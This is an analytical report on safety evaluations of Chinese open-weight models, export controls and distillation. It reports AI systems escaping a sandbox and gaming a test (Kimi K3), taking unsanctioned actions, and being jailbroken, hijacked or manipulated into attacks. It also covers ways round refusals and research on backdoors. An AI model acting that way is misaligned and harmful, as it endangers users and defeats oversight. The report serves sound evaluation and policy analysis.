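Ten attempts are too few to measure K3's success rate well. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10% and the attempts are independent, an attacker who runs the model ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. On a real network, however, failed attempts might alert the defenders.

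The simulated network had no defenders, setting off an alarm carried no penalty, and the network's designers made sure that an attack could succeed. UK AISI and CAISI therefore concluded only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself, if someone tells it to and gives it access to the network.

Irregular, a private evaluator, found a similar difference between the two Chinese models. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2 often completed the early stages of a long simulated attack but never finished one. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 recovered from failed approaches and was much more reliable over long attacks. Neither model solved anything in Irregular's hardest set, which requires original research into software flaws.

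### Refusals

Whether GLM-5.2 refuses a harmful request depends on how the person asks. The model refused most of the 30 requests CAISI sent that each stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, such as sabotage or evading a victim's defences. CAISI then tried 30 publicly available jailbreaks and used whichever worked best. The model still refused most requests, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

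GLM-5.2 never refused, however, on ten ExploitBench tasks, which require the model to build an attack but don't mention a victim. It worked for up to 300 turns. A hacker could therefore get help without a jailbreak by leaving out the criminal purpose.

This also explains an apparent conflict with SaferAI's report that GLM-5.2 refused none of its tasks in hacking or dual-use biology. SaferAI gave the model tasks to carry out, while CAISI used 30 requests in which a bad intention was explicit. The results are compatible if GLM-5.2 reacts mainly to openly malicious language.

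GLM-5.2 answered more of CAISI's sensitive biology questions than American models did, and in more detail, but it answered fewer than the other Chinese models in the test. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, so a model that confidently gave wrong instructions would look as dangerous as one that gave correct ones. The test therefore doesn't measure how much an attacker would learn.

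R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models that CAISI tested in 2025, responded to 94% of openly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI changed its questions and jailbreaks between the two reports, so these percentages can't be compared with GLM-5.2's results. But in the 2026 tests, GLM-5.2 appeared harder to jailbreak than the other Chinese open models.

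V4 Pro refused some of UK AISI's hacking exercises, mostly ones that involved taking apart a program to see how it works. The testers got around these refusals by asking again a few times. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks in the joint UK and US evaluation.

Closed models have weak safeguards too. The Next Web reported that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that work on many different requests) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put American and Chinese models through the same tests and found all of them highly vulnerable to deliberate attack.

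### Resistance to hijacking

People increasingly use AI agents to read email, browse websites and edit files. CAISI describes agent hijacking as an attack in which someone hides instructions in something the agent will read. The agent may then follow them and, for example, send out its user's private data.

In CAISI's 2025 evaluation, agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents running on leading American models. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords.

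CAISI tested GLM-5.2 as an agent handling email, calendars and documents in a simulated office. It combined four malicious tasks with three places to hide the instructions for them. For each combination, it tried 31 publicly known attacks on one set of examples, then used the best one on new examples. None of the selected attacks hijacked GLM-5.2 on the new examples.

CAISI then used an automated system to develop new attacks against each model, but only for one task and one hiding place. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than other open models but fewer than closed American ones. Despite its perfect score against published attacks, it was still vulnerable to new ones.

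Developers have a stronger commercial reason to prevent hijacking than to refuse harmful requests. Customers may switch to another model if a hijacked agent gives away their passwords, while refusals mostly protect people who aren't customers. Resistance to hijacking should also be more likely to last after an open release, because the person running the model wants to keep it. GLM-5.2's results fit this pattern, since it resisted known hijacking attacks but helped build exploits without refusing. However, one model isn't enough to show that customer demand was the reason.

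### Censorship

CAISI also tests whether models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's positions, which is separate from whether they can help with an attack. In 2025, NIST reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading party narratives as the American models did.

Kimi K2 Thinking's answers depended heavily on the language of the question. When CAISI tested it with a larger set of questions, the model agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, but only 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. R1-0528 was about as censored as K2 Thinking in Chinese. An American company that tested K2 Thinking only in English could miss most of the problem.

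The test checks only for the Chinese government's narratives, so it can show that a Chinese model repeats them but not whether American models are politically neutral.

### Kimi K3 and the open test environment

In August 2026, the security company Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3 had escaped a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep a model from reaching outside systems during a test. Frontier ran the test independently of UK AISI, using software that UK AISI provides for free, as Insurance Journal (2026) explains. Some press reports nonetheless connected UK AISI with the incident.

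eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* reports that the sandbox's network settings allowed some internet traffic, including to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. K3 used this route to reach information outside the test. Frontier called the behaviour specification gaming, pursuing the score in a way the tester didn't intend. UK AISI replied that the people who use its software are responsible for the set-up.

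Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, acknowledged the leak but argued that K3's use of it suggested the model lacked internal guardrails. The evidence for that is weak, because K3 didn't try to break into another company's website, and a model that hasn't been told to stay offline may use an open connection like any other tool. Frontier also warned that other models with strong reasoning would probably find the same shortcut, according to The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshots AI model breaks out of testing environment researchers say*. If so, the incident does little to distinguish K3 from its competitors, and the OpenAI model that hacked Hugging Face in July had done far more damage.

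A leak like this can also spoil a test, because a model that looks up the answer gets credit for skill it may not have. But evaluators sometimes need to allow internet access. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute tests some models with this access and fewer filters to find out what an attacker could do with them. In a separate case, AI agents in one of the institute's tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

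### Whether the comparisons are fair

Switching off the filters on American models is a reasonable way to find out which country's models are most capable. Open models can run without filters anyway, and a test that stopped GPT-5.5 at its first blocked request would measure little of its skill. But the result overstates what an ordinary attacker gains by choosing an American model, because the models that reached 28.5 steps in the simulated attack ran without the filters that their customers face. K3's average of 17 steps is closer to what anyone with enough computing power could get from it.

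CAISI also left out some of what an attacker might do with an open model, such as removing its trained-in refusals. UK AISI says its own tests probably underestimated open models slightly because it made no special effort to improve their performance. K3 rarely refused requests, so for that model the lack of effort to improve performance probably matters more than the refusals left in place.

In the refusal and hijacking tests, by contrast, CAISI left the filters on for the American closed models and added none to the Chinese open ones. The results are useful to a company deciding whether to download GLM-5.2 or pay for Claude, since it would get each model in roughly that condition. They are much weaker evidence that Chinese developers care less about safety, because an American open model without a filter would have the same disadvantage, and all the American models in these tests of GLM-5.2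 were closed.

| | Tested without added filters | Tested with the operator's filters |
|---|---|---|
| American model | gpt-oss would fit here | Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 |
| Chinese model | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 | Z.ai's hosted service would fit here |

CAISI compared models that differed in both nationality and openness, so its results can't separate the effects of the two. To do that, it would also have to test models from the empty cells of this table. The same problem affects the 2025 findings on DeepSeek. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran those models from their weights. The tests therefore left out the separate risk-control system that DeepSeek says makes R1 much safer.

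The number of tests also matters. CAISI based its estimate of K3's overall hacking capability on ExploitBench alone, while its estimates for other models drew on several benchmarks. It therefore gives K3 a wider margin of error, but that margin can't account for skills that ExploitBench doesn't test.

CAISI also has a stake in the result. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. When CAISI released the DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, described the work as comparing "American vs. adversary AI" and said that American AI dominates. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House had since tightened its control over CAISI.

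There is little sign that this has distorted the scores. CAISI chose its benchmarks for V4 Pro before seeing the results, and it has published findings favourable to Chinese models, such as V4 Pro's low cost and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. Its estimate that GLM-5.2 hacks about as well as Opus 4.6 matches the results of UK AISI's short exercises and Irregular's findings, though Irregular found GLM-5.2 less reliable. Z.ai later published the same ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2 and K3 as the joint evaluation, so it evidently didn't dispute them.

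Political pressure could affect which models CAISI tests and how officials describe the results. CAISI uses American models as the baseline in its reports on Chinese ones, so a serious flaw in an American open model might get less attention. Outsiders can repeat the public benchmarks but not CAISI's private tests of hijacking and refusals. Keeping those tests private is partly justified, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass them.

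### Whether developers changed their models

No open-weight developer has publicly said that it changed a model because of one of these evaluations. Moonshot set the release date for K3's weights before UK AISI and CAISI published their results, and it kept to that date. When The Standard reported the sandbox incident, Moonshot hadn't replied to Reuters about it. The Next Web reported that Z.ai didn't answer TechCrunch's questions about SaferAI's findings.

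Z.ai is the most plausible case of an indirect effect. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 would build exploits without refusing. A month later, Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights to strengthen the model's safeguards. But Z.ai attributed the delay to GLM-5.3's own hacking ability. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners helped evaluate the model during the delay, and they could have found the same weakness without CAISI's help.

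Moonshot also reportedly reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro after the joint evaluation, but K3's results gave Moonshot no obvious reason to do so, since K3 performed well behind the American models.

Evaluators could give GLM-5.3 the same ten exploit tasks that GLM-5.2 never refused. If GLM-5.3 refused them, evaluators would know that Z.ai had strengthened that safeguard, but not whether CAISI's report was the reason.

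## US controls on chips, rented computing and distillation

Nobody can recall an open model's weights, so the US government's main controls apply earlier, to the chips a developer needs for training. Since November 2026 they have also covered chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Separately, American AI companies have tried to stop competitors from training on the American models' answers.

The government's stated reasons are mostly military. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the new rule on rented chips, lists weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the dangers. (BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that handles export controls.) But the controls could also make open releases less dangerous by giving defenders more time to prepare. For that to happen, each step in a chain has to lead to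 the next:

| Step | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Developers get fewer chips, or fewer answers from American models | They can't smuggle chips, rent them elsewhere, use Chinese ones or copy from another company's models |
| Training slows down | Chips or data were holding the developer back, and more efficient methods can't make up the loss |
| The capability lag grows | Closed developers keep up their pace, and nobody outside the controls publishes an equally capable open model |
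| Defenders are better prepared | They can use a comparable closed model, and they spend the extra months repairing software |

How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends partly on developers that the controls don't affect. By Raschka's count in early December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed models and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. If every Chinese developer fell behind Amazon, and Amazon kept its present distance from the leaders, the lag would grow by only 84 days. In Commey's baseline case, the extra 84 days would raise selected defenders' chance of finishing their work in time from 42% to 59%, provided they had the closed model from the start.

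### Chip controls from 2022 to early 2026

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. It has since expanded the controls, though unevenly, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Since 2022, exporters have needed a licence to ship Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used to train large models, to China.

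In October 2023 the Commerce Department extended the licence requirement to chips going to other countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China or Macau. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the department didn't say whether this included renting chips. Chinese companies couldn't buy the best chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in other countries. New data centres opened to serve them, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

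In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips. The rule would also have controlled exports of the weights of some powerful closed models, but it exempted published weights, so it would not have stopped an open release. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026. The rescission removed the control on model weights (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

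The administration also loosened the controls on some chips. From 15 January 2026, officials reviewed applications to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, instead of presuming they would refuse them, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). One condition caps the total performance of the exported chips at half that of the chips shipped to US customers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

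In May 2026, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that the licence requirement for companies headquartered in China still applied. Until further notice, it let legitimate data centres keep using the chips they already had.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It applies when a data centre outside the United States gives certain companies access to a large amount of advanced computing power. It covers companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. It also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places, such as a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company.

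Anyone who ships chips to such a data centre, knowing how it will use them, needs a licence. The operator needs one too if it starts serving these customers after the chips arrive. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the rule also covers access through an intermediary. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a company in a third country can't avoid the rule by training a model on rented chips and then supplying the model to a Chinese company.

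The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure that US export rules use for chips. That is about 750 H100s or 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). If each H100 performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second during training, a cluster of 750 would need about four months to repeat the 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations behind DeepSeek's R1, and almost 13 months to reach 10²⁵, the European Union's threshold for its strictest duties. The limit therefore allows a training run of R1's size but makes a much larger one impractical, because models are outdated within months.

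A developer can't get around the limit by splitting its work between data centres that share workloads, because the rule counts these together. It might still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected operators, which would be enough for experiments or serving customers but awkward for one long training run. The Chinese law firm AnJie Broad's *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026) finds it unclear whether the limit applies to each customer or to all covered customers of a data centre together. If two Chinese companies each rent 500 H100s from the same operator, the answer could decide whether the operator needs a licence.

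The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop. It also introduces a separate licence requirement for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. This requirement applies whatever the data centre's size, unless the recipient belongs to an American company and the exporter files monthly reports.

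Data centres that were already serving covered customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. VOA, the US government's broadcaster, reports that guidance issued on 1 December set the deadline at 17 February 2027 and confirmed that officials would judge requests case by case. AnJie Broad warns that operators must have received the licence by then, not just applied for it. Until the deadline, Chinese developers can probably keep using much of the capacity they had already rented.

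The department's authority over rented computing is disputed. It had previously advised that providing computing capacity fell outside the export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), it had also backed a bill to extend its powers, apparently believing it needed them. It now says its 2023 rule already prohibited this kind of rental, a claim Morrison Foerster calls contestable. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the new rule and directed its release, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that government agencies disagreed about it.

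### Megaspeed and Alibaba's Apex subsidiary

On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, a company with AI data centres in Malaysia, to the Entity List of organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American technology. The department suspected it of diverting AI chips to China. It also listed several related companies in South-East Asia and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*. Alibaba said it would challenge the listing and that Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

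Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports disagreement over how much the Megaspeed listing will achieve. Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls in the Biden administration, pointed out that the department had omitted the Footnote 4 designation, which extends a listing to foreign products made with American technology. Most of Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so McGuire expects the listing to have almost no effect on Megaspeed's purchases of them.

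Tom's Hardware disagrees, because a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. It thinks the omission may let Megaspeed keep buying weaker chips and networking equipment. The listing makes licences for the best chips harder to get, because officials now start from a presumption of refusal. Malaysia's trade ministry also said it would advise the country's data centres not to serve the listed companies, which could disrupt Megaspeed's use of the equipment it already has.

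### How distillation works

A Chinese developer can save computing power through distillation. It sends questions to someone else's strong model (the teacher), keeps the useful answers and trains its own model (the student) on them. It pays for each answer once and can reuse it in training as often as it likes.

NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) describes a small example of distillation from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

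Distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, and the student model still needs a large amount of ordinary training first. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, and developers in other countries use it too. The dispute is about companies that collect a teacher model's answers on a large scale after its owner has forbidden this.

### The accusations and the reasons for caution

Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models linked to suspected distillation. It attributed them to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. OpenAI said it had disrupted an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. US officials had accused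 Moonshot of distillation in July, and in September the US government publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance. It told a Chinese newspaper in July that the gains came from original changes to the model's design. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when they met their American counterparts the same month. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments.

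Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders can't examine the account records behind the accusations. Anthropic's total also counts exchanges rather than the examples a developer eventually trained on. Even if each exchange yielded 5,000 tokens, the total would be 1 trillion tokens, about 7% of the text DeepSeek used to train R1's base model, and it would be split among several companies. Outputs on that scale could improve specific skills, especially reasoning and programming, but couldn't replace a model's basic training.

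Reuters found better evidence that the practice is widespread when it reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and job advertisements, many of which openly describe training on American models' answers. A separate Reuters review, in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that military researchers had done the same. These documents can't show how much of K3's ability came from distillation and how much from Moonshot's own work, so they don't settle the dispute over K3.

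### How American companies try to prevent it

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes Anthropic's countermeasures against distillation. Anthropic stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which some had done to draw out the model's reasoning. It also made it harder to get at a newer model's reasoning through an older one. Anthropic uses a two-stage system to detect accounts that extract answers in bulk, then cuts their quotas, bans them or charges them for requests that return nothing useful.

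Anthropic claims that these measures reduced the reasoning text that outsiders could extract by 90 to 99%, and that its detection system wrongly flags legitimate use less than 0.1% of the time. Nobody outside the company appears to have checked either figure. If the error rate applies to accounts, a service with a million honest customers could wrongly flag up to 1,000 of them. Anthropic acknowledges that the measures disrupt some legitimate users and cost it revenue.

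It also urged other American companies to adopt similar defences, since developers could otherwise distil from a less protected model. A person familiar with Moonshot's work told Reuters that the company has already turned to distilling from Google and Meta models. Google and Meta may find it harder to respond because both publish the weights of some models. Anyone who runs Meta's Muse Glimmer on their own computers can collect as many answers as they like without an account that Meta could block.

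### Whether a distilled model keeps the safeguards

Distillation can't transfer some of the teacher model's safeguards to the student. Filters, identity checks and monitoring run on its developer's servers, so another developer that copies only the teacher's answers has to build its own.

The student could learn to refuse harmful requests if the developer keeps examples of the teacher refusing them. But a developer that wants to improve the student's programming or mathematics has little reason to ask the teacher harmful questions, and would probably discard any refusals as useless. Distillation might also weaken the student's existing refusals, because it is a form of fine-tuning, which Casper and colleagues warn can accidentally damage a model's safeguards.

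A teacher model's safeguards may instead limit the student's abilities. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 is weak at cyber exploits because Claude's answers contained little hacking to learn from. But K3 tried every attack that UK AISI and CAISI gave it, so if Moonshot did train it on Claude's answers, K3 may have missed some hacking skills without learning to refuse. A developer can also fill such a gap itself, as Z.ai did when it trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws.

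The existing tests can't show how distillation affects a model's refusals, because UK AISI and CAISI tested only finished models. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious requests, even though Anthropic also accuses its developer, Z.ai, of distilling Claude. The model could have learned those refusals from Claude or from Z.ai's own safety training. To measure the effect of distillation, researchers would need to train copies of the same model with and without a teacher model's answers, then give them all the same harmful requests.

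### Effects on release schedules

Z.ai planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but had not done so by 26 November. A person cited in a Reuters report carried by The Business Times blamed the delay partly on better defences against distillation. Z.ai hoped to finish the model, which has about 3 trillion parameters, by the end of the year. The new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

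The rule can't have caused much of the delay so far, because it had been in force for only a week and existing data centres had until February to get a licence. Training such a large model is also hard enough to cause delays on its own.

Moonshot is more exposed to the rule because it rents its training compute and prefers overseas providers. KIberblick cites a report in The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for Kimi K3. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. If Moonshot lost all its overseas computing, the usual six months between major releases is expected to grow to 12 or more, and Kimi K4 might not arrive until around mid-2027.

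These forecasts come from unnamed people, and the longest delays assume that Moonshot loses all overseas access. Moonshot has abandoned a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips at an Indonesian data centre, but it has stepped up efforts to rent in Europe. European data centres also need a licence above the limit, so Moonshot could avoid the rule there only by staying within the limit at each one. Supplies in South-East Asia may shrink further, because Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

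Chinese developers can also try to reduce how many chips they need. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large. If that is true, the controls will slow Z.ai's progress less than its chip supply suggests.

Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to build systems around its Ascend chips, while Alibaba is counting on its own chips. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that Chinese chipmakers still struggle to supply enough capacity for training. He expects it to become clear in 2027 whether their systems can run reliably for long periods. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks Chinese models will fall further behind American ones in the near term, but that switching to domestic chips could later leave Chinese developers less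 vulnerable to American controls. If he is right, the controls would give defenders extra time now but become less useful each time the United States tightened them.

Chan also expects the two kinds of pressure to affect releases at different speeds. Defences against distillation mainly affect the later stages of training, so they can slow the next minor update. A shortage of rented chips does more to disrupt the long initial training a new flagship model needs, so its effect on releases may not show for months.

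### Less safety work, or more time for it

A shortage of chips could reduce safety work because developers use the same chips for testing as for training. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, it assumed an attacker could spend more than $1 million on computing. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip per hour, $1 million would rent about 750 H100s for four weeks. A company limited to that many rented chips would have to delay its next model by a month to run a test of that size. Safety measures that need less computing would be easier to keep. For example, the whole filtering run in the *Deep Ignorance* experiment took a day and a half on 80 chips.

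Scarce computing also gives developers a reason to release weights openly, because other companies can then run the models for customers. The new rule may strengthen this incentive. It restricts computing provided to Chinese companies or on their behalf, but it doesn't appear to prevent an American or European host from running Kimi K3 for its own customers. Moonshot can therefore reach users abroad by publishing a model's weights, without renting chips to serve them.

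The controls slow only some developers, which weakens the opposite prediction, that slower releases will give developers more time to test. Two months of testing would be less of a setback if a model stayed competitive for a year, but American companies would go on releasing better models while a Chinese company waited. The reported delays are also in training, and Z.ai can't run a final safety test on GLM-5.5 until it has finished the model. A company already months late may be more tempted to shorten that test.

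Moonshot ran short of capacity after it launched K3, which is some evidence that scarcity encourages open release. But Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max private under the same controls, so a company can choose differently, especially if it has its own cloud business.

No public evidence shows that a Chinese developer has cut safety work for lack of chips, or that a delay caused by the controls has led to more testing. Reuters' sources attribute the delays to computing and training data, not to safety reviews. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for a security review, but it decided to do so three months before the rule took effect. A fuller account of safety tests for GLM-5.5 than for GLM-5.3 would be consistent with the more hopeful prediction, though Z.ai was already moving towards fuller disclosure.

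## National-security arguments over the use of Chinese models

American officials disagree about whether companies and agencies in the United States should use Chinese models. Opponents argue that attackers misuse the models, that the models behave badly in hidden ways, that they expose users' data, that they carry Chinese censorship, and that the United States will come to depend on them. Each claim rests on different evidence and calls for a different remedy.

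### Misuse by attackers

Critics say that Chinese models give hackers cheap, capable help with few safeguards. The best evidence comes from the American security company CrowdStrike, whose *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (29 October 2026) describes attacks on high-value targets by a group that used DeepSeek, another commercial model and a program called ARTEX. According to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, the program gives a language model a command line, a shared record of discoveries, and a planner that divides a break-in among several agents.

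CrowdStrike uses the name Vapor Panda for a hacking group it places in China. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that, from 17 October, the group used the AI-powered tool ARTEX to target more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, telecoms companies and 19 American organisations in fields such as defence and semiconductors. A person picked the targets and gave instructions at decision points, while the model chose which commands to run, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). A hacker working by hand enters up to 40 commands an hour. A CrowdStrike executive cited in The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) said the rate could exceed 1,500 with ARTEX.

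It is less clear how often the attacks succeeded. CrowdStrike's report confirms activity inside nine organisations, but the company told a reporter that the group had compromised about 140. The larger figure includes cases in which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence. The company also sells protection against such attacks, though Microsoft and Google have separately reported ARTEX attacks by other groups.

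TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, says Chinese hackers choose DeepSeek because it is fairly powerful and has weak guardrails against hacking. Its chief analyst says in NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* that the guardrails on Western models take much more effort to get around. TeamT5 had recorded no incidents involving Kimi K3, which it thinks costs hackers too much to run.

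Price may matter as much as guardrails. Vapor Panda's planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens in a single break-in. Reading that much would cost $210 at DeepSeek's lowest list price of $0.15 per million tokens and $5,600 at Claude Opus 5.5's price of $4. Discounts for text that a model has already read would lower both figures. A state-backed group could afford either cost, but a lone criminal attacking many banks might not be able to.

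The main reply is that attackers use American models too. Security Today's *AI Used as Part of Sophisticated Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports that in 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, into trying to break into about 30 targets. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026), by the security company Hunt.io, describes one operator using Claude Code and DeepSeek together in four countries. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* reports that someone who stole customer data from South Korean banks this autumn ran ARTEX mainly on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash but also used GLM-5.3, xAI's Grok 4.6 and Claude. ARTEX's documentation suggests that it can connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so a hacker who lost access to DeepSeek could switch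 to one of those.

Press accounts don't establish whether Vapor Panda ran downloaded weights or paid for DeepSeek's hosted service. If it used the hosted service, DeepSeek could have spotted the activity and closed the account, so the campaign would be evidence about how DeepSeek polices its customers. If it ran the weights itself, nobody could have cut off its access, but the same would be true of an American open-weight model.

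In either case, Americans' use of Chinese models has little effect on this danger, because Vapor Panda would still have DeepSeek even if every company in the United States stopped using it.

### Hidden or insecure behaviour

A model could also work against its user. Its developer might plant a backdoor, which is a hidden instruction that takes effect only when a particular cue appears. Training might also produce harmful behavior by accident.

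CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek's R1 for such habits in 2025. It gave the model 50 programming tasks with 121 variations in the surrounding text and ran each combination five times, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*. When the prompt mentioned a subject sensitive in China, such as Tibet or the Uyghurs, R1 became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws. A rate of 20%, for example, would rise to 30%. The 50% figure is the largest increase among the variations, each of which had only 250 runs, so it probably overstates the typical increase.

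In June 2026, the consultancy Booz Allen reported that three of the four Chinese coding models it tested wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score was 130% higher in that case than when the user was not identified.

Neither result shows sabotage. CrowdStrike's researchers link R1's behaviour to training to comply with Chinese censorship rules, which could produce insecure code as a side effect. Censorship is a less likely explanation for Booz Allen's result, since working for the US government isn't a forbidden subject. A control experiment would give American models the same cue and, in other trials, tell them that the user worked for the Chinese government.

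The Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank that wants Americans to use fewer Chinese models, acknowledges that there is no public evidence of a state-planted backdoor in any of them. It argues that users still shouldn't bear the burden of proof, because Chinese law obliges companies to cooperate with state intelligence work. It also cites research by Anthropic and UK AISI in which as few as 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model. Anyone can post such documents online, where an American developer could unknowingly collect them as training data, but a Chinese developer could also add them to its own training data on purpose.

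Open weights make this problem easier to investigate. A company can test the exact copy it plans to use, and that copy won't change afterwards, whereas the operator of a hosted service can replace the model or treat one customer differently. Testing still can't rule out a backdoor, because the tester doesn't know which cue would trigger it.

### Exposure of user data

People send AI models confidential code, medical questions and government documents. InformationWeek's *China’s DeepSeek Suspects Cyberattack as Chatbot Prompts Security Concerns* reports that under its privacy policy in January 2025, DeepSeek stored users' conversations on servers in China. Security experts worried that the Chinese government could obtain those conversations.

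This applies to DeepSeek's app and hosted service. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology cited by Semafor, argues that safety depends on who owns and operates the server, not on who made the model:

| Where the Chinese model runs | Who can read the prompts |
|---|---|
| The developer's own service in China | The developer, and potentially the Chinese government |
| An American hosting company | The host, under American law |
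| The user's own computers | The user, unless the model can send data out |

The last condition matters for agents, because a hijacked agent can send out private files wherever it runs. CAISI found in 2025 that agents running on DeepSeek's models were much easier to hijack than those running on American ones. The Manhattan Institute notes that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss was at least as resistant as every DeepSeek model in that study, so open weights alone don't explain the weakness. The institute suggests that China may have deliberately left its models vulnerable, but less work on security would explain the result equally well. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 later resisted all the published hijacking attacks that CAISI selected.

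### Political censorship

Moving a Chinese model to an American server doesn't remove the censorship trained into it. When CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from their weights, the models still repeated Chinese government narratives more often than American models did, even in English. Anyone who builds a chatbot for schools or a news service on such a model may pass those answers on to the public.

In CrowdStrike's test, R1 also refused to write code nearly half the time for some politically sensitive prompts, after planning how to write it. A charity that works with Uyghur refugees could therefore find the model unreliable even for building a website.

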